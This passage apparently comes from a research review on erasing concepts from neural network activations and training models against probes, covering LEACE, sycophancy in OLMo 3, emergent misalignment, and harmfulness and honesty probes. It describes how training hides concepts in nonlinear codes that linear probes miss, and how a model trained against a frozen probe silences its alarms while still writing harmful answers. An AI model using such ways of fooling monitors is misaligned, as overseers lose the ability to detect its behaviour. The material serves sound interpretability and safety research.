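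The team estimated the background's direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, by taking the difference between the mean activations for the two backgrounds. To compare fixed and refreshed directions, they penalized the classifier's output for depending on this direction, rather than erasing it. The Gradient penalty squares the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along the direction. The Gradient × Input penalty multiplies that rate by the activation's position along the direction before squaring. For a linear output layer, an infinitely strong penalty of either kind changes the prediction in the same way as an erasure, so the theory should apply here at least roughly.

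With the penalty fixed on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background's difference of means moved steadily away from that direction. Without a penalty, the difference of means barely moved. As in the worked example, the encoder was representing the background in a direction the penalty didn't cover.

The team then recomputed the direction at regular intervals so that the penalty would keep following the background. They compared intervals of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, with ten random seeds each, using Gradient × Input at the model's last layer. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. Each refresh sharply reduced the output's dependence on the background, and 50 steps were too few for it to grow back. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the dependence grew back in between, and accuracy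 dropped further after each refresh before recovering.

A refresh also removes an encoding that the classifier had started to use, so the task loss rises and the pressure to rebuild increases again. The pressure fades as the classifier learns to do without the background. Learning this was probably easier in Waterbirds than in many real tasks, because the bird alone predicts every training label. If the background had supplied information that the bird did not, some pressure to rebuild would have remained however well the classifier learned.

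Once a refreshed penalty has blocked re-encoding, training can still satisfy it if the classifier stops using the background or the encoder stops representing it. With the Gradient penalty, the background stayed readable at the last layer, with an AUROC near 1.0 even for the original direction. With the Gradient × Input penalty, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each type of bird, and a refitted nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background. This penalty includes the activation's position along the direction as a factor, so the encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking that position to zero. Blocking the gradient through that factor kept the background readable, so the loss of readability came from the form of the penalty and not from the refreshing.

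The results also depended on the layer. When the team applied the refreshed penalties at the ninth layer instead, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.0 under every penalty, and worst-group accuracy was 86% to 94%.

### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

The language-model experiment concerns sycophancy, here meaning that a model abandons its answer when a user objects. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. The better replies came from a large model and the worse ones from a small model. A language model used as a judge classified less than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and filtering the data hardly reduced the model's sycophancy.

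Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking multiple-choice questions, objecting to the model's answer, and counting how often the model changed it. They computed a sycophancy direction as the difference of means between conversations in which the model changed its answer and those in which it kept it. During DPO, they applied Gradient × Input to this direction at layer 17 of 32 so that the model's preference between two replies would not depend on it. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model still made the benchmark gains that DPO normally brings. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

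For monitoring, the team followed one run of the 7-billion-parameter model over 975 steps and recomputed the penalised direction every 10 steps. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed perfect throughout. The concept therefore became somewhat harder to find with the original direction (level 1 of the monitoring scale) but not with a refitted one (level 2). The difference of means gained a component perpendicular to the original direction, but this component levelled off at a smaller size than the one still along it.

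The perfect score came from an easy test. The test used 96 pairs of ready-made replies, in which one reply opened with words such as "You're right, I apologize" and the other with words such as "I stand by my answer". The probe read the activations on those words. Almost any language model represents such a difference in wording, so the test could not have detected a loss of subtler information about whether the model was about to give in. The drop to 0.931 is hard to attribute because it comes from a single run, and preference training might have caused some of it even without a penalty.

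The location of the weight changes is better evidence for the theory. The team took a model trained with ordinary DPO and replaced some of its blocks with the same blocks from a penalised model. Replacing five consecutive blocks recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy when the last of the five was at the penalised layer or one layer above it. Replacing a single block below the penalised layer recovered at most 20%, and replacing one above it recovered nothing. The effect therefore depended on several blocks just below the penalised layer, which is consistent with a signal that reaches all of them. The swaps located the change that reduces sycophancy, but they did not show where the model re-encoded the concept.

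### Erasing a concept to steer what a model learns

Erasing concepts during training can also stop a model from learning unwanted behavior. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), erases chosen concepts from the activations during fine-tuning so that the training data cannot strengthen the model's use of them.

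The effect of erasing a concept during fine-tuning is more likely to last after the erasure ends if the model didn't already rely on that concept. In the linear analysis, the output weight along the erased direction gets no gradient and keeps its initial value, so any earlier reliance returns when the erasure ends, as it did in the worked example. If there was no earlier reliance, fine-tuning cannot have added any along that direction, and the effect should last. Emergent misalignment is closer to this second case, since the model behaves well before fine-tuning. But the model could still encode the concept in another direction, and in a residual network earlier blocks can still change how strongly they write along the erased one.

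Nadaf (2026) independently tested this kind of erasure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The unmodified model read identical answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two readings gave a small set of directions to erase. Projecting these out throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out the same number of random directions had no effect.

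The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the result doesn't show that erasure blocked only the unwanted lesson. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient, while leaving the activations alone, made almost no difference (26.6% misaligned answers against 26.7%). This is probably because the concept was still present in the activations, so changes elsewhere in the weights could still use it.

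Erasing a learned concept only after training can be less effective than erasing it during fine-tuning. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), setting a few features to zero while a model generated text left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with those features set to zero reduced it to 0%. This is one test of one behaviour, so it is weak evidence for how long such effects last.

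A simpler alternative is to stop fine-tuning early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that in runs that ended in emergent misalignment, an average of 93% of the task learning happened before the misalignment appeared. The paper still credits concept ablation fine-tuning with a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, though it requires interpretability work on each model.

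**Longer training.** A related method, *BLOCK-EM*, gives the clearest evidence of what happens when the pressure continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are easier to interpret, to find 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

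After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalty gave a similar reduction, from 38% to 3%, with almost no loss of coherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, so this method separated the narrow behaviour from the broad misalignment.

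With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- The 20 features might have changed their meaning, so that the penalty no longer targeted the right thing. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which counts against this, but only weakly, since good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable meanings.
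- The layers above the penalty might have learned to recover the concept. Misalignment also returned when these layers were frozen, so the recovery did not need any change in them.
- The layers up to the penalty might have encoded the concept in other directions at layer 20. Replacing the activation there with the original model's, for each token of the answer, eliminated the misalignment while leaving all the weights unchanged.

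The third explanation fits best. Replacing a whole activation cannot show which directions matter, but a new search at layer 20 of the realigned-then-misaligned model found other features that could influence misalignment. When the team repeated the long training with a penalty on both the old and the new features, misalignment was consistently lower.

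## How repeated erasure can produce a nonlinear code

A fixed eraser fails because training re-encodes the concept in a direction that the eraser doesn't cover. Fel and colleagues tried refitting the eraser as the concept moved, using a small network and several refit rates. The network kept access to the concept at every rate. The linear encoding kept coming back when refits were infrequent and mostly stopped when they were frequent, but even then the network continued to use the concept through a code that linear probes can't detect.

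### Slow and fast refits

The network had the same design as in the fixed-erasure test, with one ReLU block on each side of the eraser. This time the team recomputed the erased direction, along which the activation covaries with the unwanted feature, every $K$ steps over 6,000 training steps. They then fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the erased activations and measured the network's task accuracy just after a fresh erasure. If the network relied on a linear encoding of the feature, a fresh erasure should reduce its accuracy to what the core features alone allow, or lower.

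The first two rows of the table come from one random seed. The last row comes from a separate version with five seeds and shows the state late in training.

| Refit interval | Linear probe, $R^2$ | Nonlinear probe, $R^2$ | Accuracy after a fresh erasure | Best possible accuracy with the feature | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | – | about 0.50 | 0.806 | 0.652 |
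| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.806 | 0.652 |
| 20 steps, five seeds | 0.12–0.27 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.792 | 0.608 |

With slow refits, a linear probe easily finds the feature, and a fresh erasure reduces the network to guessing. The network then performs worse than one that never had the feature, because the eraser again also removes part of the core.

With fast refits, the linear probe detects almost nothing. But the network could not reach an accuracy of 0.80 without the feature, so it must still be using the feature. A developer who checked only the linear probe would conclude that the erasure had worked.

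Each refit deletes the current linear encoding and leaves any nonlinear one in place. The nonlinear part of the activation therefore kept growing across refits, from a relative size of 0.04 to about 0.29. This growth may also explain why the linear probe stayed near zero between refits. The correlation between the network's error and the feature drives the linear rebuild, and little of that correlation remains once the nonlinear code has restored the lost predictions.

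The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is uncertain. In the single-seed run, the network kept a linear encoding to the end when the eraser was refitted every 20 steps. In the five-seed version, the same interval produced the nonlinear code every time. For the first 500 steps the linear encoding returned between refits, with an average $R^2$ of 0.89 to 0.98. Between steps 600 and 800, accuracy after a fresh erasure rose to within 0.01 of the best possible, and it stayed there. The two versions used different tasks, since their accuracy ceilings differ, but it isn't clear what caused the different results. Frequent refits favour the nonlinear code, and the longest interval that still produces it probably depends on the task and the length of training.

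### The product inside a ReLU layer

An ordinary ReLU unit already produces this code. Suppose a unit receives $a + b$, where $a$ is a core feature, equal to 3 or −3, and $b$ is the concept, equal to 1 or −1. All four combinations are equally likely. The unit outputs $a + b$ when $a = 3$ and 0 when $a = -3$, so its output depends on $b$ only when $a = 3$.

Let the activation consist of this unit's output and $b$. Their covariances with $b$ are 0.5 and 1, so the eraser projects out the direction (0.5, 1). This leaves a single number proportional to $v = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - b/2$.

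| $a$ | $b$ | ReLU$(a+b)$ | $v$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average of $v$ is now 1.5 for both values of $b$, so no linear probe predicts $b$ better than a constant guess. But $v$ still depends on $b$: when $a$ is positive, the higher value of $v$ means $b = 1$, and when $a$ is negative, the lower value does. The eraser removed the average effect of $b$ and left the deviations from that average, whose sign depends on $a$. As in the earlier $(a, ab)$ example, the concept is still present but multiplied by another quantity.

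Fel and colleagues show that the same holds for any $a$ and $b$ that are not both zero, by splitting the unit's output into three parts:

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) = \tfrac12\big(a + \max(|a|,|b|)\big) + \tfrac12\, b + \tfrac12\,\frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The first part is the same for $b$ and $-b$. The second is linear in $b$, and the eraser removes it. The third is a compressed product, which has the sign of $ab$ and the size of the smaller of $|a|$ and $|b|$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and symmetric around zero, this product is uncorrelated with $b$. A linear eraser acts only on correlations with the concept, so it leaves the product unchanged.

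A layer contains many such units, each with its own weight on the core features. Averaged over units with random weights, the compressed products smooth into approximately

$$\frac{ab}{\sqrt{(\pi/2)\,a^2 + b^2}}.$$

The trained network's code looked much like this. The unwanted feature times a weighted sum of the core features, divided by the length of the input, explained 92 to 94% of the code's variance.

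Even a network with random weights contains the code. After an erasure in the untrained network, a linear probe could not recover the feature, but a nonlinear probe did, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.95. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of how small networks compute logical functions, reports a related result for a first layer frozen at random values. A weighted sum of that layer's neurons could still approximate the AND of two features, which is their product when features are 0 or 1. In the five-seed experiment, frequent refits roughly tripled the size of the existing nonlinear code, from 8–9% of the activation's size to 27–29%, and the block above learned to read it during training.

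### Why a later layer has to decode the product

A linear output layer can't use the code, as Fel and colleagues prove for squared loss. Let $\delta$ be the prediction minus the target, $x_u$ the unwanted feature, and $\beta$ its weight in the best linear prediction. Let $h_{\text{odd}}$ be the part of the activation that changes sign when $x_u$ does. Just after an exact erasure, the prediction lacks the term $\beta x_u$, so the average error on a given input is $-\beta x_u$. Output weights $w$ could lower the loss by reading the code only if that reading correlated with the error. But

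$$E[\delta\, w \cdot h_{\text{odd}}] = -\beta\, w \cdot E[x_u h_{\text{odd}}] = 0,$$

because the erasure has left every entry of $h_{\text{odd}}$ uncorrelated with $x_u$. A small change in the output weights would help on some inputs and hurt just as much on others.

A nonlinear layer can still recover the concept because its output can increase with the code's value on some inputs and decrease on others. In the worked example, two ReLU units can compute $|v - 1.5|$, which is 2 when $b = 1$ and 1 when $b = -1$, so a subsequent linear layer can recover the concept again.

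The team tested this by removing the block above the eraser, so that a linear output layer read the activations directly. With refits every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe still recovered the feature with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but accuracy fell to 0.50. With refits every 20 steps and five seeds, accuracy reached chance after about 600 steps and the output became nearly constant. Each refit had removed some of the core features along with the rebuilt concept, and the network had no other way to use the concept.

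A nonlinear probe can therefore detect a concept that the model cannot use. Given this and the result from the untrained network, a high score from a nonlinear probe is weak evidence that training has hidden anything.

In a transformer, many nonlinear layers usually follow an edit at a middle layer. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a single ReLU layer can make the AND of every pair of features approximately readable by a linear probe, provided that the features are clearly encoded, few are active at once, and the layer is wide enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes two weakly encoded features whose AND no such layer can make linearly separable. The later layers can therefore often decode a nonlinear code, but this is not guaranteed.

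Learning the decoder also takes time. At first, the block above has no weights suited to the code, and the code itself is weak and badly arranged, so improving either one alone barely lowers the loss. The linear rebuild avoids this problem because it uses output weights that already read the core features. In the five-seed runs, the linear encoding was back within 20 steps, while the nonlinear route took several hundred. A short fine-tuning run with frequent refits might end before the nonlinear code takes over, but nobody has established how long that would take in a large model.

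### LEACE at the ninth layer of DINOv2

The closest match in a large network is the DINOv2 bird classifier, which was trained while LEACE erased the background at the ninth layer. Linear probes could hardly detect the background there, but a refitted nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. With plain projection and with INLP, the iterative eraser, a nonlinear probe could also still read the background, while a probe along the original direction fell to chance.

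LEACE had made the average activations for land and water backgrounds equal, but the two sets of activations were still spread in different directions. A nonlinear probe can use that difference, and a ReLU-like layer can turn it back into a difference in averages. Fel and colleagues claim only that information about the background survived in these second-order statistics, not that DINOv2 learned the exact code of the small network.

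It is less clear that training produced this encoding. The original nonlinear probe also stayed above 0.98, so much of the information it used was probably there from the start. Image models with frozen weights show a similar gap between linear and nonlinear probes after LEACE. The recovery two layers later also doesn't prove that those layers decoded the product, because attention could have brought in background information from other parts of the image. Repeating the test used on the small network, by measuring the classifier's behaviour right after a fresh erasure, would have been more informative.

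When the team applied the erasers at DINOv2's last layer instead, both the refitted nonlinear probe and the original direction failed. They say no nonlinear code formed because there was no nonlinear decoder above that layer. However, they describe a setup that pairs the trainable encoder with a three-layer nonlinear classifier, which apparently could have served as a decoder. If so, the lack of a decoder doesn't explain why no nonlinear code appeared.

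### When the encoder stops representing the concept

The Gradient × Input penalty had the opposite effect at the same last layer. Training can lower this penalty either by making the classifier ignore the background or by shrinking the activation's component along the background direction. The plain Gradient penalty doesn't include this component, and with a ReLU classifier it sends no gradient to the encoder.

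Fel and colleagues multiplied the gradient through the position by a factor between 0 and 1 to find out which solution training reaches. With small factors, the original probe detected the background as well as it did after ordinary training. Above a critical value, the probe abruptly stopped detecting it, and stronger penalties lowered that value. Because this test used only the original probe, it can't show whether the background information was removed or moved to another direction.

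Refitted probes give better evidence of removal. Even a refitted nonlinear probe failed in the main comparison, but a second measurement, which tracked refitted probes through training, showed a smaller drop in performance. The AUROC of the linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and the nonlinear probe was never more than 0.02 ahead of the linear one. An AUROC of 0.84 is well above chance, so removal was only partial in this second measurement. In ResNet-50, an older image model, the same penalty left the background linearly readable throughout.

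### Telling removal from hiding

At the ninth layer, after LEACE, the refitted linear probe performed much worse than the refitted nonlinear probe. After Gradient × Input, the performance of both probes fell. A drop in both is therefore evidence that the concept was removed, as long as the nonlinear probe is good enough to detect any remaining nonlinear code.

One way to check is to use several kinds of nonlinear probe, as Simai and colleagues did for their own nonlinear eraser. On one dataset, a four-layer network predicted the concept 2.8 points better than always guessing the majority class, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each activation by the labels of similar ones, was 7.2 points better. On the biographies, three kinds of probe scored within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the majority guess. Such agreement makes it less likely that much information about the concept remains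 undetected, though a different kind of probe might still find it.

A shrinking encoding doesn't prove removal either. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a small autoencoder to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reconstructing one feature. They focused on models in which this feature shared an axis with another. With the encoder held fixed, the feature's output switched off, and its AUROC for detecting the feature fell to 0.505. Restoring a single offset in the output layer raised this to 0.815, because the signal was still present below the threshold at which the output switches on.

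The same fix failed when the encoder could also change. The length of the feature's contribution to the compressed activation fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still detect some of the feature, even though it was gone by these measures. Samanta and colleagues also found that training only the other 15 outputs could weaken the feature, because its contribution interfered with theirs. This suggests that a network with limited capacity may shrink a concept's encoding even when no part of the loss targets that concept.

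Behavioural tests can show whether a model still uses a concept, but not whether the concept is still present. In the small network, 0.652 was the highest accuracy possible without the feature, so higher accuracy just after a fresh erasure proved that the network was using the feature. Fel and colleagues knew this ceiling because they had generated the data themselves. For most language-model tasks, nobody knows how well the model could do without a particular concept. In the bird classifiers, accuracy also did not show how detectable the background was. Both the Gradient penalty and Gradient × Input raised worst-group accuracy to at least 93%, but only Gradient × Input made the background harder to detect.

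### Erasing second-order information as well

If the concept survives as a product, an eraser could target products too. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends LEACE's theorem to polynomial probes. A degree-2 probe can't beat a constant guess if all classes have the same averages and covariances. For degree 3, the guarantee also requires equal averages of all three-way products, and higher degrees follow the same pattern.

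Each such guarantee means the concept can still be encoded in statistics of the next order. For example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent and equal to 1 or −1, where $b$ is the concept. The entries of the activation $(a, c, abc)$ have the same averages and covariances for both values of $b$, but their product is $b$.

Quirke and Belrose erased class information from image datasets and trained networks on the result. Linear erasure with LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss in every architecture they tried, but the networks could still learn from the information that remained. Their exact quadratic eraser, QLEACE, applies a different transformation to each class, and modern image networks learned to recognise these transformations. After about 16 epochs, their loss dropped sharply, and it ended lower than on the unedited images. A variant that applies one transformation to every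 image avoids this problem but leaves some quadratic information in place. Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known quadratic erasers are unreliable.

They edited the input data once, before training, so they didn't test a quadratic eraser refitted inside a network as it learns. Fel and colleagues expect that a network could respond to stronger constraints by moving a concept into interactions among several core features, or by spreading it across layers or tokens. They say the forms they found may not be the only ones.

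The nonlinear code may also be rarer in large models than the small network suggests. In experiments on harmful answers, the team trained language models through a probe refitted after every update, which should favour a nonlinear code. But a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than that of a refitted linear probe, about the same gap as in a model trained without the probe.

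## Training a model against a fixed or a refitted probe

The eraser experiments removed a concept and tested whether training on the task loss would restore it. Training against a probe makes the removal part of the loss. The procedure fits a probe to predict the concept and trains the network to lower the probe's score or make its predictions worse. The outcome of this adversarial game depends heavily on whether the probe keeps learning while the network changes.

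### Demographic traits in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to train networks to classify tweets without encoding the author's race, gender or age. An encoder, a small recurrent network, turned each tweet into a vector. For the main task, a classifier used this vector to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A third network, the adversary, used the same vector to predict the demographic trait.

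The adversary was trained to minimise its own prediction loss $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the encoder and classifier were trained to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary makes it possible to train both in one backward pass. The layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass, so the error signal that improves the adversary also changes the encoder to make the adversary worse.

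The datasets were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and stayed there, which looks like complete removal of the trait. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and fitted a new classifier with the adversary's architecture to the vectors of the same tweets. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy.

| Main task | Trait | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
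| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all four cases, the training adversary's final accuracy was within four points of chance. Adversarial training had removed more than half of the recoverable signal in the first row but less than a fifth in the third, so the adversary's accuracy could not be used to infer how much signal remained.

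Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because a new classifier reached 58% to 64% accuracy even on the training tweets. It should have failed there if the encoder had removed the information only from those tweets. Stronger adversaries didn't reliably close the gap either. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy of recovering race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network no longer learned the main task. Restarting the adversary from new weights every few epochs didn't help.

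A stripped-down version of the game shows how an adversary can stay at chance while the trait remains readable. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the two class means along one direction, and let $w$ be the adversary's weight on that direction. The adversary does better than chance when $w\delta$ is positive. When $w\delta$ is small, its loss falls in proportion to $w\delta$, so simultaneous gradient steps change the two quantities at rates proportional to

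$$\dot w = \delta, \qquad \dot \delta = -w.$$

Starting from $w = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the solution is $w = \sin t$ and $\delta = \cos t$, so both oscillate indefinitely. Their product is positive half the time and negative the other half, so the adversary's accuracy averages to chance. But the gap $\delta$ is zero only at two instants per cycle, and its average size is $2/\pi$, or 64% of its initial value. If training stops at almost any other moment, $\delta$ stays fixed and a new classifier can find the gap.

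Real training involves many directions and a task loss, which can damp or distort such cycles. Still, Elazar and Goldberg saw the adversary's accuracy fluctuate around 50%. An adversary may be at chance only because the encoder changes faster than the adversary can adapt.

### What later tests changed

The new classifier's success also needs checking on text from other sources. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, which repeated the gender and age experiments. On held-out tweets from the original collection, the new classifiers' accuracy after adversarial training was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, it was between 48.3% and 52.6%, except for age in blogs, where it was 55.1%.

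Classifiers fitted to the ordinary networks mostly failed on the other sources too. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the recovered signal consisted of accidental patterns in one collection of tweets, and that anyone testing for leakage needs data from another source. They didn't repeat the race experiments, where the original evidence was stronger. In the sentiment task, the new classifier had reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets the encoder hadn't been trained on, though they came from the same corpus.

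Researchers who wanted to remove such traits then had reasons to look for alternatives to adversarial training. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical and that INLP and R-LACE dealt better with leakage. The race corpus is still in use, and Simai and colleagues used it to test their nonlinear eraser.

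A trait can remain in a model's activations without having much effect on its decisions. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) applied adversarial training to chest X-ray classifiers. For one lung condition, the classifiers had only small fairness gaps between demographic groups, even though a patient's group was still easy to predict from the activations.

### Harmfulness probes as the training signal

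Libon and colleagues, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used a similar game for a different purpose. They wanted to change what a language model writes, and they hoped that the concept would stay readable. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. A probe scores the activation of every token in the answers, with positive scores meaning harmful.
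3. Gradient descent on the score changes the model through LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the existing weights.
4. The probe stays as it was or learns from the changed model, depending on the experiment.

For a token with activation $h$ and probe score $z(h)$, the loss is the hinge

$$\max(0,\; 1 + z(h)).$$

The loss term is zero once the score is −1 or lower, so tokens safely on the harmless side contribute no gradient. For other tokens, the gradient passes through the score into the activations, so this is training through a probe.

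A second term penalises drift from the base model, measured as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the base and trained models' next-token probabilities on answers to ordinary instructions. The penalty preserves existing abilities, but it covers only harmless exchanges. The loss therefore doesn't constrain how the model answers a harmful prompt, beyond requiring a low probe score.

The team compared a linear probe with a 16-part nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe passes the activation through a ReLU layer and computes 16 linear scores from the result, one per part. It flags a token if any score is positive, and the loss sums the hinges of all 16 scores. The probe is fitted to have at least one part flag each harmful token and no part flag a harmless one. Varying the number of parts from 1 to 64 made little difference.

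A frozen probe kept its initial weights throughout. An updated probe continued learning after every model update, for 2,000 steps if it was linear and 500 if it had 16 parts. A third version, retrained from scratch each time, behaved much like the updated one. All refits for harmfulness used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled answers, and the current model processed these answers again for each refit.

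The harmfulness experiments required models that comply with harmful requests. The team used Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, an edit that deletes the direction responsible for refusals, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developer released without a moderation mechanism. They trained both for up to 50 steps with the probe at layer 19. For the honesty experiments, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B for up to 30 steps, with probes at layers 20 to 35 fitted to examples in which a model had been told to lie or to be honest.

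### How training gets around a frozen probe

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for both models and both kinds of probe. This score is StrongREJECT, an automatic grade from 0 to 1.

The hinge loss makes this outcome easy to reach. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation is $w$ for every token that scores above −1, whatever the token means. Gradient descent therefore pushes all these activations in the same direction, $-w$, and shifting them all by the same amount is enough to bring the loss to zero.

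In the two-dimensional picture from the beginning, harmful requests centre on (3, 1) and harmless ones on (1, 1), and the probe has weights (1, 0) and offset −2. The loss at the harmful centre is 2. Shifting everything by (−2, 0) moves the centres to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with scores of −1 and −3. The loss at both centres is now zero, although the two groups are as far apart as before. If later layers compensate for the shift, the model's answers need not change.

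Libon and colleagues observed much the same thing in the real models. The frozen linear probe's average scores on harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful average crossed the probe's decision boundary, but the two groups stayed separable.

A uniform downward shift in the probe's scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so lowering the threshold would restore the alarm. If the operator kept the old threshold, the alarms would stop while the model continued to write harmful answers.

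### What changes when the probe keeps learning

Refitting the probe removes the benefit of a shift shared by all activations, because the shift also moves the activations of the labelled answers, and the refitted boundary moves with them. Training can then lower the loss by making the activations for harmful and harmless text more alike, or by making the model write text that the current probe scores as harmless.

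In the tweet experiments, the text was fixed, so the encoder could change only its representation. The tweet adversary also learned alongside the encoder, while the updated probes had hundreds or thousands of steps to catch up after each model update. These two differences may explain why continued updating changed the model's behaviour in the updated-probe experiments but only produced an adversary at chance in the tweet experiments.

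The table gives harmfulness scores on 40 prompts from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests that was not used for training or for choosing checkpoints. For each run, the team chose the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness on a separate set of 100 prompts, considering only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the base model's performance on three general benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, abliterated |
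| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Frozen 16-part probe | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Updated 16-part probe | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO on 750 pairs of answers | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The Llama model trained with the updated linear probe scored 0.22, then 0.35 when the team scored it again on the same prompts. Every gap between frozen and updated probes is larger than this 0.13 difference.

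The improvement survived abliteration but not fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. Abliteration raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but it changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07, probably because they had few explicit refusals to lose. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with the updated 16-part probe from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model scored 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Training on unrelated material also brought back erased objects in image generators.

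The MASK honesty benchmark measures how often a model's answers under pressure to say something else are consistent with the beliefs it states when asked plainly. Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 before training. Training with updated probes raised the score to 0.63 for the single linear probe, 0.70 for the 16-part nonlinear one and 0.75 for a 16-part linear one, while the model kept at least 95% of its performance on the general benchmarks.

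These scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose each checkpoint, from up to 30 candidates, by its score on the same 100 prompts. A score near 0.5 on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of many checkpoints will owe its score partly to luck, which makes the differences between the three probes hard to interpret. A gain of 0.16 to 0.28 is more than luck alone is likely to produce, but a fresh set of prompts would give a better estimate of its size.

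### What the safer answers were

A model can get a low harmfulness score without refusing. In the harmfulness experiments, a language model sorted the answers into categories, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of them at the selected checkpoints with updated probes. The title of what appears to be an earlier version of the work, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, suggests that refusals were more common.

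In many answers, the model reinterpreted the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be an exceptionally flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers only appeared to comply, such as a program with invented functions or with a placeholder where the harmful part would be.

Broken text was also common, especially from Mistral. Some answers repeated the same sentence. In one case, the trained Llama model responded to a request for fake customer reviews by announcing a strategy and then counting from 1 to 61. Mistral's scores of 0.01 and 0.06 therefore partly reflect a failure to write coherent answers to harmful prompts. Broken text doesn't help anyone do harm, so there is no reason for a harmfulness grader to penalise it.

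The loss allows all these outcomes. It rewards activations on the harmless side of the boundary, so a repetitive fragment can satisfy it as well as a clear refusal can. The KL penalty doesn't protect fluency on harmful prompts because it applies only to ordinary instructions. The general benchmarks don't measure this fluency either, and neither does the team's test for excessive refusals, in which the trained models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts.

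In the honesty experiments, the answers stayed coherent and on topic, so the gain in honesty doesn't come from broken text. When told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the base Qwen model made up whistleblowers and suppressed records. The model trained with the 16-part nonlinear probe responded that there was no credible evidence for the claim and described the fossils instead.

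### Readable to a new probe

After training, the team fitted new linear probes to the models and tested the probes on 250 held-out examples per class. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer.

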